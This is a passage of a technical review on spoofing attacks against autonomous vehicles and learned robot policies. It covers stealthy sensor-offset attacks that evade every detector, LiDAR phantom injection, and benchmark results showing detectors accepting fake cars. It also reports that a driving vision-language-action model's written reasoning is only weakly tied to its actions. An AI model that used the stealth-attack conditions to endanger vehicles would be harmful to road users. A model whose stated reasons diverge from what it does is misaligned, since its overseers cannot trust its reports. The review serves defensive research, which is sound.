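The detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as ordinary episodes, as the theory requires. But an undetectable attack is not always harmful. In Hopper, the victim kept 71 per cent of its reward under the perfect attack.

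The low detection rates for ε-illusory attacks are weaker evidence, because the adversary was trained to avoid one-step prediction errors and the detector checked for much the same errors. A check that covers a longer history might do better. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the example of a process that passes through B or C and later ends in E or F at random. Under attack, B always leads to E and C always leads to F. Each step still has the right probability, so only a check that includes the earlier state can detect the pattern.

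On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked episodes but 3.1 per cent of ordinary ones, so the two distributions can't be identical. The false observations were apparently too predictable, which this detector didn't check for but another could in principle.

Ten graduate students also tried to spot the attacks. They first watched videos of the normal CartPole and Pendulum systems, then judged 42 short clips. They marked 34 per cent of the unattacked clips as suspicious, compared with 32 per cent of the ε-illusory ones and over 80 per cent of those with older attacks. The study was small, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long, which left little time for evidence to build up.

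Two existing methods for making policies more robust did little to limit the damage. An early version of the learned attack scored 67 against an undefended victim, where a higher score means a greater loss of reward. Adding random noise to the victim's observations reduced the score to 59, and training the victim alongside an adversary reduced it to 65.

### Staying hidden from a controlled vehicle

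Experiments on illusory attacks show that they can work in particular simulations. Khazraei and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can push a machine into an unsafe state without any check detecting it. The proof covers both end-to-end and modular systems.

The attack makes a machine's sensors report a state that is offset from its true state. Let x be the true state of a car, including its position in the lane, and let s be the offset. The attacker replaces the images and other sensor readings with those the car would receive at x − s. The controller then keeps x − s near the centre of the lane, so the real car is off-centre by roughly s.

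In a linear system, it is easy to see why this can go unnoticed. If u is the steering command and w is random disturbance, the true state changes from one step to the next according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

The attacker lets the offset change according to s(t+1) = A s(t). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(x − s)(t+1) = A (x − s)(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

The false state therefore follows the same law as a genuine state, with the same disturbances. The only abnormal moment is when the attacker introduces the offset, which can be tiny at first. In an unstable system, where small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them, the offset then grows by itself. If it grows by 10 per cent per step, an offset of one millimetre exceeds a metre after 73 steps.

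The general theorem extends this to nonlinear systems. It applies when the controller, without an attack, returns the machine to its normal state exponentially fast, and when deviations would grow without the controller. The noise must also be Gaussian, and there must be limits on how abruptly the machine's dynamics and the controller's responses can change. The attacker can then move the machine a chosen distance α from its normal state while every check's detection rate stays at most ε above its false-alarm rate.

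The attacker must know how the machine moves in response to commands and be able to alter every reading that a check would use. For a nonlinear system, the attacker also benefits from a running estimate of the true state. The more accurate the estimate, the closer ε can be to zero. Without one, the attacker can still plan the offset from the dynamics alone, but causing more damage then raises the risk of detection. Neither version requires knowledge of the noise or of the neural network that interprets the images.

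A controller that corrects errors quickly can make the attack easier to hide. The initial offset creates a gap between the false state and the state the car would have had without the attack. The proof uses the sum of the squared gaps over all steps to limit the total KL divergence. If the controller closes 10 per cent of the gap per step, the squares add up to about 5.3 times the first one, compared with about 1.3 times if it closes half the gap per step. This is only an upper limit on the evidence of an attack, so it doesn't prove that a slower controller would expose the attack. A slower controller would also drive worse when there is no attack.

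Khazraei and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated car travelling at 25 metres per second, with a learned controller that steered from camera images and a heading measurement. The initial offset included a heading error of 0.001 radians, which at that speed makes the car drift sideways by 2.5 centimetres a second. The car left the centre of the lane on whichever side the attacker chose. Over 1,000 runs, two standard alarm methods, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, raised no more alarms during the attack than before it. In a second simulation, of an inverted pendulum, the attack became easier to detect as the attacker's estimate of the true state got worse.

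Later work has extended the theory more than it has tested it on vehicles. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems* applies the same notion of ε-stealth to nonlinear control. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) models a continuous-time system in which an attacker alters the disturbances acting on it and a controller can halt the system after detecting an anomaly.

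The theorem applies more naturally to a gradual drift out of a lane than to a phantom object. A phantom wall can cause an emergency stop within a second, even if the vehicle's dynamics are stable. But the general bound applies to both, because neither is detectable if the spoofed history matches a genuine one.

### What a real attacker has to match

Matching a complete history is much harder with a laser beside the road than in a simulator. Khazraei and colleagues acknowledge that injecting laser points may not be enough for their attack, and suggest that the attacker would have to change the data inside the camera, its driver software or its connection to the controller. Such an attack would no longer be spoofing from outside the vehicle. Sato and colleagues' false objects jumped between scans even on the easily spoofed VLP-16, whereas the theoretical attacks depend on smooth, consistent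 motion.

An exact illusory attack becomes harder to formulate with each additional time step, because the terms for that step depend on the entire history before it. Jain (2024), in *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the exact formulation to two time steps in a custom environment. A LiDAR making ten scans a second produces two steps in a fifth of a second, each with thousands of distances. An attacker doesn't need an exact match to fool an ordinary detector, but the proof that no detector can succeed doesn't cover an approximate match with a large total variation distance (TV).

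An attacker also has to reproduce how the sensors' readings normally occur together. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks* distinguishes between checking each measurement separately and checking them all together. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each report an obstacle in 1 per cent of scans, normally in the same scans. If an attack makes them report obstacles at the same rate but in different scans, each sensor's record looks normal by itself. But comparing the two records reveals the attack whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, at least if the sensors are reliable enough that they otherwise rarely disagree.

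A single trustworthy measurement can also help the policy, if it matters for the task and the policy has practiced relying on it. In CartPole, Franzmeyer and colleagues let the victim policy observe the pole correctly while the adversary falsified the cart's position and speed. A victim that had trained against an adversary scored 182 out of 500, compared with 10 for a victim without that training. When the cart's measurements were genuine and the pole's were false, the trained victim scored only 16.

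Where a check sits in the system also affects what it can detect. Khazraei and colleagues' proof uses the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. If a phantom has an implausible shape but the right shortest distances, the 30 sector values that the robot policy in *EIDA* receives won't reveal the shape. A check on the full point cloud might still detect it.

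A defender can also make the history harder to match by adding something the attacker can't predict. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) notes that attacks that a system's structure makes undetectable typically require active detection, in which the system does something to provoke a revealing response. The challenge-response method for LiDAR does this by withholding pulses at random moments and comparing each return with the sensor's secret record of when it fired, so spoofed returns have to be consistent with that record.

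For example, suppose a LiDAR withholds one pulse in 1,000, and an attacker who fires on the expected schedule needs 2,000 points for a convincing car. The chance that at least one false return arrives during a silence in a single scan is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent. By Guo's estimate of background light, sunlight would trigger the receiver in only about one silence in 8,000. Ignoring interference from other LiDARs, TV is therefore at least 0.86 after one scan, which takes a tenth of a second, even if the phantom's shape and motion are flawless. An attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses still passes this test, but only with phantoms farther from the sensor than the relay.

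## Why a learned policy reacts to a false obstacle as if it were real

The statistical limit applies to the best possible check. A trained policy can fall well short of that limit because training optimizes its actions for reward rather than its ability to detect spoofing. In most training, a policy can earn all the available reward without telling spoofed returns from genuine ones.

### What training gives a policy reason to learn

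*Immersive Explainability* (2025) lists the rewards for a typical robot that learned to navigate by LiDAR. The robot gains 20 points for reaching the goal, loses 20 for a collision and loses 1 for running out of time. Much smaller penalties discourage delay, jerky movement and passing within 40 centimetres of an obstacle.

Suppose a robot with these rewards drives down a corridor and its LiDAR shows an obstacle across the full width. The robot can stop until it runs out of time, or it can drive on. Stopping loses 1 point whether the obstacle is real or false. Driving on loses 20 points if the obstacle is real and gains 20 if it is false, because the robot then reaches its goal. The table gives the average reward for three rules, ignoring the smaller penalties. A "mark" is anything that distinguishes a false obstacle from a real one, such as the 35-centimetre jumps between scans that Sato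 and colleagues measured.

| Obstacles in the corridor | Always stop | Always drive on | Drive on only if marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real | −1 | −20 | −1 |
| 10% fake, all fakes marked | −1 | −16 | +1.1 |
| 10% fake, no fakes marked | −1 | −16 | −1 |

If every obstacle in training is real, the robot never encounters a mark that identifies a phantom. A policy that stops for every obstacle therefore earns the same reward as one that stops unless it detects such a mark, so the reward does not favour the policy that could tell phantoms from real obstacles.

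Once marked fakes appear in training, the rule that uses the mark earns 2.1 points more per blocked corridor, so training moves the network towards that rule. But an attacker can remove the mark by holding the false points steady, and the robot then stops for every fake, just as it would have without the extra training. An attacker who can put the mark on a real obstacle does more harm, because the robot drives into the obstacle.

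Adding unmarked false obstacles to the training doesn't solve this. If real and false obstacles look identical, the robot has to treat them alike, and driving on earns more reward on average only when more than 47.5 per cent of them are false. At 60 per cent, training would teach the robot to drive into all of them, including the 40 per cent that are real. The threshold depends only on the rewards. A later section covers how to weigh hitting a real obstacle against reacting to a false one.

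Some reward schemes would penalise a robot for driving through a phantom even in training. Jestel and colleagues, for instance, penalise short LiDAR distances whether or not anything solid is there. Wisniewski and colleagues started from a simulator that inferred collisions from the LiDAR, so a false short distance could count as a crash. They changed it to register physical contact instead.

Imitation learning is a partial exception. Recordings of real driving can include steam, spray and stray returns that the human driver ignored, so a network trained on them can learn to ignore such returns too. But a spoofed car resembles the real cars that drivers braked for, and ordinary recordings are unlikely to contain any spoofed ones.

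Preprocessing can also discard what distinguishes spoofed returns from genuine ones, as the 30 sector values in *EIDA* discard an obstacle's shape. Gebauer and Bennewitz (2021), in *The Pitfall of More Powerful Autoencoders in Lidar-Based Navigation*, turned each scan into a black-and-white image of the surrounding 20 by 20 metres, with cells 6.25 centimetres wide. The image shows only whether each cell contains a return, so it loses the strength of the echo. A second network then compressed the image into 16 or 32 numbers, and the policy received only those. Keeping more detail may not solve this, because a compression network that reproduced the scans more accurately didn't reliably improve navigation.

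### Coping with false input and recognising it

A policy can be robust, meaning that it acts acceptably when its input is wrong, without discrimination, the ability to recognise that the input is wrong. For example, a robot that slows down near every obstacle and steers around it may be robust to phantom obstacles even though it treats them exactly as it treats real boxes.

Even if part of the network responds differently to spoofed returns, a policy that outputs only velocities cannot report this to a safety driver or another program.

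In experiments by Wisniewski and colleagues, a robot hesitated in heavy LiDAR noise, probably because the readings were unfamiliar. It is easy to mistake that response for an ability to doubt the readings.

A second policy, trained with some noise present, reached the goal in 49 of 100 runs with heavy noise, compared with 26 for the first policy, but it also crashed 51 times instead of 24. It took risks where the first policy had waited. The total penalty for running out of time was 1 point, the same as for a crash, so waiting had no advantage. The second policy was more robust as measured by goals reached, but nothing suggests that it was better at recognising which readings were wrong.

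### Small errors and whole objects

Much of the research on robust policies uses the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). In an ordinary Markov decision process, the policy observes the state s and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and the action, and gives a reward. In the adversarial version, the policy observes a false state ν(s) and bases its action on that, but the environment still responds to the true s.

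The adversary must choose ν(s) from a set B(s), which usually contains states close to s, such as those within the sensor's measurement error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues impose this limit because an adversary who could report any state might make the problem trivial.

A policy's worst possible adversary can provably always be found, but a single policy that does best in every state against such an adversary may not exist. In one example with three states, an adversary who misreports the state reduces to zero the reward of the policy that would be optimal without interference, while a policy that acts at random still earns something. The random policy is more robust because it ignores its observations, so it can't tell false observations from real ones.

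They also limit how much reward an adversary can take away:

loss ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

Here R is the largest reward in a single step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any false state the adversary may report. If γ is 0.99 and R is 1, the loss is at most 19,802 × D. Total discounted reward can vary by at most 200 in that case, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 1 per cent. The bound is mainly useful for guiding training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues add a penalty when the policy acts differently on neighbouring states, so that its behaviour changes smoothly with its observations.

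That helps with small errors across many readings, but a phantom makes a large change to a few. In later experiments, the same group let the adversary change each number in the observation by between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the task. If a LiDAR policy scaled 30 metres to 1, a change of 0.05 would be 1.5 metres. A phantom 3 metres away in a corridor that is clear for 20 metres changes the affected readings by 17 metres, or 0.57 on that scale.

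Enlarging B(s) to include such changes would make a clear corridor and a blocked one neighbours, so the penalty would push the policy to act the same way in both. The robot would have to stop in clear corridors or drive into real walls.

### What memory adds

A policy needs earlier observations to detect that a wall appeared suddenly, jumped sideways or didn't get closer as the robot advanced, because a single scan can't show any of this.

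Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain why in a second paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). If the adversary's method stays fixed, each false observation gives some information about the hidden true state, and the best policy generally depends on the whole history. They demonstrate this on a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary can report a position one cell away from the true one. A policy without memory repeatedly fell into a trap. A policy with eight memory states, calculated by a planning program for that adversary, reached the target almost as well as if there had been no attack.

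Learned policies for larger tasks gained less. The researchers compared ordinary networks with recurrent ones, which carry information from one step to the next. They trained some of each by alternating training between the policy and an adversary, so that each kept adapting to the other. The table gives average rewards in four simulated tasks of moving a jointed body. All rows except the first show the result under the most damaging of six types of attack.

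| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, ordinary training, no attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| No memory, ordinary training | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Memory, ordinary training | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| No memory, trained with adversary | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| Memory, trained with adversary | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| Memory, trained with adversary and smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

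Without an adversary in training, memory made little difference, and the result on HalfCheetah was slightly worse. This fits the corridor example, since a policy trained without false observations doesn't learn to use its history against them. With an adversary in training, memory improved the average on all four tasks, although results varied so much between episodes that the gain on HalfCheetah is little evidence of a real improvement. All these attacks changed the observations only slightly, so the table doesn't show how much memory would help against an inserted object.

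The length of the policy's memory also matters. Jestel and colleagues' basic policy receives three scans at a time. When a phantom wall appears, the oldest scan still shows a clear path, but 0.2 seconds later all three contain the wall, and the policy no longer has any record that it appeared suddenly.

### Experiments on navigation policies

Wisniewski and colleagues tested robots in a simulated 10 by 10 metre maze, with 20 LiDAR readings covering the half-circle in front of the robot. They compared two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO. With clean readings, TD3 reached the goal in 87.2 per cent of runs and PPO in 83.0 per cent. When noise affected a 7 by 7 metre area, the rates fell to 51.4 and 35.2 per cent. Training PPO with a smaller noisy area raised its rate under heavy noise to 54.0 per cent but lowered its rate on clean maps to 68.0 per cent. Training with noise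 did not help TD3.

The same team blacked out the cameras of other robots. On a map without obstacles, one policy reached the goal in all 100 runs with a working camera, but in 5 when the goal lay inside a blackout area. After training with blackouts, it succeeded 75 times, mostly by driving in circles until it found the goal. Both experiments tested sensor noise or failure, and neither inserted a false obstacle.

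Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization*, came closer to this case by falsifying the positions of real obstacles. Their defence was a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces data and another tries to distinguish it from genuine examples. It estimated each obstacle's true position for the navigation policy to use. They report that this mitigated the attacks effectively without a separate attack detector. However, a phantom obstacle has no true position for the network to estimate.

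Two studies from 2025 gave drones false readings of their own position. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo simulated a drone that receives the positions of nearby aircraft by radio and subtracts its own satellite position from them. A false satellite position therefore makes the goal and every nearby aircraft appear shifted by the same amount, but it doesn't add an aircraft.

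In one study, researchers trained a drone on gradually stronger disturbances while keeping the errors in its reward predictions similar from one stage to the next. Under a constant position error, it reached its destination within 500 steps in 99 to 100 per cent of flights. The best of the other methods designed for robustness succeeded in 20 to 24 per cent, and an ordinary policy without such training did better than several of them. Robustness to the disturbances used in training didn't carry over to a different kind of false input. The success rate counts only arrivals, so it doesn't show how safely the drone flew.

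In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) made a simulated drone steer into an obstacle 100 metres from its starting point by falsifying its reported position. The drone's policy received a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is in view, along with the direction and distance of its target. The depth image was genuine, but the attack shifted the reported position by 10 centimetres every tenth of a second, a rate that had not triggered an autopilot's built-in alarm in a separate simulation.

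The study shows example flights but gives no success rate, so we know that such a crash can happen but not how often. The flights also show that a policy can receive accurate evidence of an obstacle and fail to act on it when another input is false.

### Tests of end-to-end driving models

Few published tests put false obstacles in front of an end-to-end driving model. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. Both models use LiDAR as well as cameras, but the attacks altered only the camera images. One blurred them, another added coloured strips, and a third added ghost objects through limited changes to the pixels.

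The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. It fell by up to 99 per cent, and attacking only some of the images was enough to cause severe failures. The 99 per cent is the largest fall across all three attacks, so it doesn't measure the effect of ghost objects alone. The test also used a single route of 1,130 metres. The ghost attack aims to flood an object detector with false detections rather than place one convincing car in the lane, so the result is better evidence of how fragile the models are to altered images than of how they react to a believable false obstacle.

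Sahu and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise the attacks using three cameras and two successive images. Its training examples were labelled as normal or as a specific attack, so unlike the driving models, it was trained to tell them apart.

Other recent tests examine different problems. *Off the Rails* (2026) used pixel changes and printed patches to mislead end-to-end planners. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) surrounded two driving models with aggressive vehicles, but those vehicles existed in the simulation, so braking for them was correct.

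Vision-language-action models take camera images and text as input and output actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that these models rely on the assumption that their surroundings are consistent and their sensor signals are intact. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ten families of driving models on blurred, darkened and compressed images. These tests measure robustness to poor image quality.

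Some of these models also generate written explanations of their decisions, but these may not be a reliable way to report doubt about an obstacle. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of model, using Nvidia's Alpamayo, by corrupting the text input with changes such as scrambled words while leaving the sensor data alone. In closed-loop simulation, this pushed the vehicle off its normal course in up to 72 per cent of runs. The stated reasoning and the driving were only weakly related, and either could change while the other stayed the same. A model might therefore brake for an obstacle even after writing that it may be false, or give an unrelated reason for braking at a phantom.

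Research on robot arms offers a closer parallel to a phantom obstacle. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, examined printed patches that disrupt such models. Some patches produced the same internal features as a robot arm, as if a second arm were in view. Each of seven patch attacks cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a widely used model, to 10 per cent or less on all four groups of tasks.

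Wang and colleagues' defence compares the arm's actual position, measured at its joints, with the position indicated by the model's visual features. It detected the patches accurately without retraining the model. The evidence against the patches was already available, but the models' training did not reward checking it.

### What a convincing test would need

A test of discrimination has to compare a phantom with a real obstacle in the same place. If a driving model brakes for the phantom, that alone doesn't show whether it confused the two, since it might brake for anything unusual. Ignoring the phantom proves little as well if the model would also have hit a real car. At least five conditions are necessary:

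| What is ahead | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model brakes without cause |
| A spoofing device that is switched off | Whether the device itself affects the driving |
| A real car | Whether the model still stops when it should |
| A phantom with returns identical to the real car's | Whether the simulation is sound, since the model should respond as it does to the real car |
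| A phantom with the errors of real spoofing equipment | Whether the model uses those errors to discriminate |

*MirrorGuard* (2026) shows the value of such controls, although it tested the modular system Autoware and used a mirror instead of injected returns. When the mirror's reflection was switched off in the simulator, the vehicle detected no phantom and didn't stop, so the reflection must have caused the stops. A second vehicle following behind hit the first in every attack run and in no others.

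The test also has to be closed-loop, with false returns that change correctly as the vehicle moves. The phantoms in *ATLAS* stay at a fixed distance from the vehicle. That suits a test of object detectors, but in a closed-loop test they would look like a car driving ahead at the vehicle's own speed. If only one sensor is attacked, the others should still show an empty road, because a model that combines sensors might use the contradiction.

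The simulator in *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) could support part of this. It reconstructs recorded streets and generates matching camera and LiDAR data even when the driving model leaves the recorded path, and other road users react to the vehicle. When the researchers replayed recorded traffic instead, they counted too many collisions overall but too few caused by the tested vehicle. A phantom test with replayed traffic could have the same problem, because a recorded car behind the vehicle would keep its original speed however early the vehicle braked.

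## Why an object detector's confidence does not show that an object exists

An object detector gives every object it reports a confidence score, and systems such as Autoware drop the objects that score too low. The score measures how closely the sensor data resemble the objects that people labelled in the training data. A well-made phantom resembles those objects too, so it can score high enough to pass a spoofing check that discards low-scoring objects.

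### What the score measures

Autoware's default detector, CenterPoint, is a typical example. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) describes it as a network that converts a point cloud into a map seen from above. Every location on the map has a value between 0 and 1 for each class of object. People have drawn a box around each car in the training data, and training pushes the car value towards 1 at the centre of each box and towards 0 elsewhere. A peak on the map becomes a detection, and the height of the peak is the first part of the detection's score.

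In a two-stage version of CenterPoint, a second network estimates how well the proposed box fits. The overlap of two boxes is the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. The second network learns to predict

I = min(1, max(0, 2 × overlap − 0.5))

where the overlap is between the proposed box and the labelled one. I is 0 for an overlap of 0.25 or less and 1 for an overlap of 0.75 or more. The final confidence is the square root of the peak's height times the predicted I, so a peak of 0.8 and an I of 0.7 give a confidence of 0.75.

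Both parts of the score predict where a person would have drawn a box, and they don't depend on where the light came from. Ordinary training data also contain no convincing fake cars labelled as fake. An exact copy of a real car's returns, including the gap the car would leave in the background, therefore gets the same score as the car.

Checking a detector's confidence scores against ordinary driving doesn't show how reliable they are under spoofing. Suppose 95 per cent of the boxes that score above 0.9 on roads without spoofing contain a real car. On a road where an attacker injects copies of cars, boxes with the same scores might all be empty.

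Many detectors also discard evidence that could expose a poor copy. Each return shows that the beam met nothing before the measured point, but a plain list of points doesn't record this. In *What You See is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) gave a detector called PointPillars a map of the space that the beams had crossed. Its accuracy on ordinary driving data rose from 31.5 to 35.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the original detector had not made full use of that information.

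Detectors also report false objects in real sensor data when there is no attack. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) tested the detector PV-RCNN on ghost reflections, such as a person who appeared to stand behind a glass wall. With conventional LiDAR signal processing, the detector labelled 67.9 per cent of the ghosts as pedestrians.

### The Apollo experiments of 2019

Early spoofing equipment couldn't produce a good copy of a car. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) injected about 100 points into a VLP-16 LiDAR, around 60 of them reliably, across 8 degrees. They then digitally added spoofed points to LiDAR recordings from Apollo and ran Apollo's detector on the result.

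Injecting points blindly did not make Apollo report an obstacle in any test. The researchers replayed the recorded points unchanged, placed them in 100 directions around the car, and generated 100 random shapes of 160 points each.

They succeeded more often when they adjusted the position and height of the points to raise the detector's outputs. With 60 points, this produced an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75 per cent of attempts. Apollo classified all of these obstacles as vehicles, even though a real car at that distance can return a thousand points. One phantom made from 20 spoofed points became a 283-point obstacle because Apollo grouped nearby road returns with it.

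The successful phantoms didn't necessarily have high confidence, since Apollo required a value of only 0.5 for each map cell and an average confidence of 0.1 for each group of cells. Still, the experiment shows that a detector can report a vehicle from points that hardly resemble one.

In Apollo's simulator, a phantom object made the planner cut the car's speed from 43 kilometres an hour to zero within a second. An ordinary car can't brake that hard, and the simulator didn't model the vehicle's physics, so the result shows that the planner decided to stop, not how a real car would have stopped. The attack also required full access to the detector's neural network.

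### How *ATLAS* tests newer detectors

The 2026 benchmark *ATLAS* tests a simpler attack that requires no knowledge of the detector. The attack takes the returns of labelled vehicles from Waymo's public driving data and inserts them into other scenes. The benchmark includes twelve versions of 195 drives, each about 20 seconds long. Six versions contain injected vehicles and six have points removed to hide real vehicles, for a total of more than 460,000 point clouds.

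Each phantom has 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points. In half of the injection tests, the phantom stays a fixed distance ahead of the vehicle as it moves. In the other half, it stays at one place on the road while the vehicle approaches. Phantoms appear for 3.2 seconds at a time, with 3.2-second breaks in between. The simulation deletes injected points that would lie behind a real surface and nearly all real returns that the phantom would block, so an injected car hides the background much as a real one would.

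An injection succeeds if the detector reports a box that overlaps the phantom's intended box by at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no reported box overlaps the real vehicle's box by at least 0.7. The table shows the results for parked phantoms with 500–1,000 points and for the widest removal attack, which deletes 90 per cent of the points across 60 degrees. Clean accuracy is mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds.

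| Detector | LiDAR scans used | Clean accuracy | Phantoms accepted | Real vehicles missed under removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1, plus cameras | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
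| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors accepted only 14 to 23 per cent of parked phantoms with 100–200 points. All nine detectors accepted parked phantoms more often than moving ones, regardless of the number of points. LoGoNet accepted more than a third of the densest parked phantoms, even though it also used camera images, which the attack left unchanged.

The 0.7 overlap requirement makes these injection rates conservative. If a detector reports a 4.5-metre car at the right size but 80 centimetres too far forward, the overlap is just under 0.7 and the attack counts as a failure, although the planner would probably still brake. Sato and colleagues' simulations counted any overlap, which partly explains why detectors detected precisely placed phantoms far more often there. For removal, the requirement overstates the attack's success, because a real vehicle counts as missed even when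 the detector reports it slightly out of place.

The attack barely changes the standard accuracy score. MSF-8f accepted 54 per cent of the densest parked phantoms, but its accuracy fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because the data contain many real objects for each phantom. A developer who looked only at that score would probably not notice a problem.

For most detectors and most kinds of injection, at least 20 per cent of the accepted phantoms had high confidence scores, above 0.7. (A caption in *ATLAS* gives this figure as 25 per cent.) The main exception was PHiM, which mostly gave moving phantoms scores below 0.4. Denser phantoms generally scored higher.

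Raising the confidence threshold to 0.7 would remove many phantoms, but it would also discard most of the real vehicles that a detector still finds after a removal attack has hidden some of their points. In most settings, fewer than 20 per cent of those detections scored above 0.7.

### Why better detectors accept more phantoms

The main result of *ATLAS* is that detectors with better results on clean data tend to resist removal attacks better but accept more phantoms. Across the nine detectors, those that rank higher at resisting one attack tend to rank lower at resisting the other (R² = 0.87).

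However, the number of scans seems to matter more than clean accuracy. DSVT uses one scan and is almost five points more accurate than CenterPoint-4f, but it accepted fewer phantoms and missed more real vehicles under removal attacks. CenterPoint-4f has the same basic design as CenterPoint but combines four scans into one point cloud. Combining scans raised phantom acceptance from 32 to 45 per cent and reduced missed vehicles from 77 to 59 per cent.

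Combining scans gives the detector more points from a stationary phantom, and more of the points that survive a removal attack. When no points survive, the extra scans help little. In the 20-degree attack, which deletes every point in the targeted area, every detector missed at least 94 per cent of the vehicles. The four multi-scan results aren't independent, because MSF and PTT both start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes.

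These detectors have memory, but they rely mainly on the newest scan and use earlier ones mainly to refine what they find in it. They can therefore accept a car that appears from nowhere. In one removal test, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47 per cent of vehicles when only the newest scan was false, although the three earlier scans still showed them. It missed about 15 per cent when the newest scan was genuine and the three earlier ones were false. Phantom acceptance also dropped quickly once genuine scans resumed.

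An even simpler reason for the trade-off may be that a detector that can recognise a real car from a few hundred points should also recognise a copy of those points. To tell whether a detector is unusually vulnerable to phantoms, researchers would have to compare how often it accepts phantoms with how often it detects real cars at the same distance and with the same number of points.

### Ground-truth sampling

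*ATLAS* proposes a more specific cause, a training method called ground-truth sampling, which came into use with the detector SECOND, according to *Real3D-Aug* (2022). Before training, a program cuts the points of labelled objects out of their scenes and stores them. During training, it pastes randomly chosen objects and their labels into other scenes, leaving out any object that would collide with something already there. It doesn't check whether a pasted object would be visible, so a trailer can appear behind a solid wall.

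Ground-truth sampling gives detectors more examples of rare objects, but it also rewards them for reporting objects that were never in the scene, which a spoofing check should reject. It may therefore make detectors more likely to accept injected cars.

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect evidence in *Real-Aug*. They trained CenterPoint without pasted objects and tested it on scenes that contained them. It kept 74.4 per cent of its usual accuracy, or 93.3 per cent when the researchers placed the objects at more realistic distances, angles and heights. A detector that has never encountered pasted objects may handle crude insertions poorly but realistic ones fairly well. The phantoms in *ATLAS* are closer to the realistic kind, since they stand on the ground and block the view behind them.

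Zhan and colleagues also found that ground-truth sampling made CenterPoint detect more bicycles but report more false detections of them. In their data, the method increased the ratio of bicycle cells to background cells 19-fold, but increased the ratio for cars, which were already common, by only 1 per cent. *ATLAS* injects vehicles and uses a different dataset, so ground-truth sampling could affect its results much less than the bicycle result suggests.

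### What the memory module shows

To investigate the cause, *ATLAS* adds a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) to PHiM. Before the detector runs, LOT uses neighbouring sectors of the same scan to predict which parts of the surroundings are occupied. It then averages that prediction with the current measurement and discards data from places that score low.

They trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

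| Attack | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Moving phantom, 100–200 points | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Moving phantom, 300–500 points | 18.9% | 20.9% |
| Moving phantom, 500–1,000 points | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| Parked phantom, 100–200 points | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Parked phantom, 300–500 points | 24.4% | 30.2% |
| Parked phantom, 500–1,000 points | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| Removal across 20 degrees | 99.9% | 99.9% |
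| Removal across 60 degrees | 86.8% | 82.3% |

LOT helped against removal at all six widths, though by less than one percentage point at three of them. It made injection more successful in five of six settings, and the average increase across all six was 2.4 points.

The researchers argue that false data building up over several scans can't explain the worse injection results, because LOT works within a single scan. They take this as support for their other explanation, ground-truth sampling. But the experiment tests that explanation only indirectly, because it changed the memory module and not the training method. LOT also raised PHiM's clean accuracy from 49.0 to 54.3, and a detector that finds more real cars would probably accept more injected copies too. The module was trained on labelled boxes, which may have taught it to keep data that look like labelled objects.

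All the attacks were simulated, and the copied cars lack some of the errors that real spoofing equipment produces, such as jumps between scans. *ATLAS* acknowledges that its ranking of detectors still needs testing with physical equipment.

### A direct test of the cause

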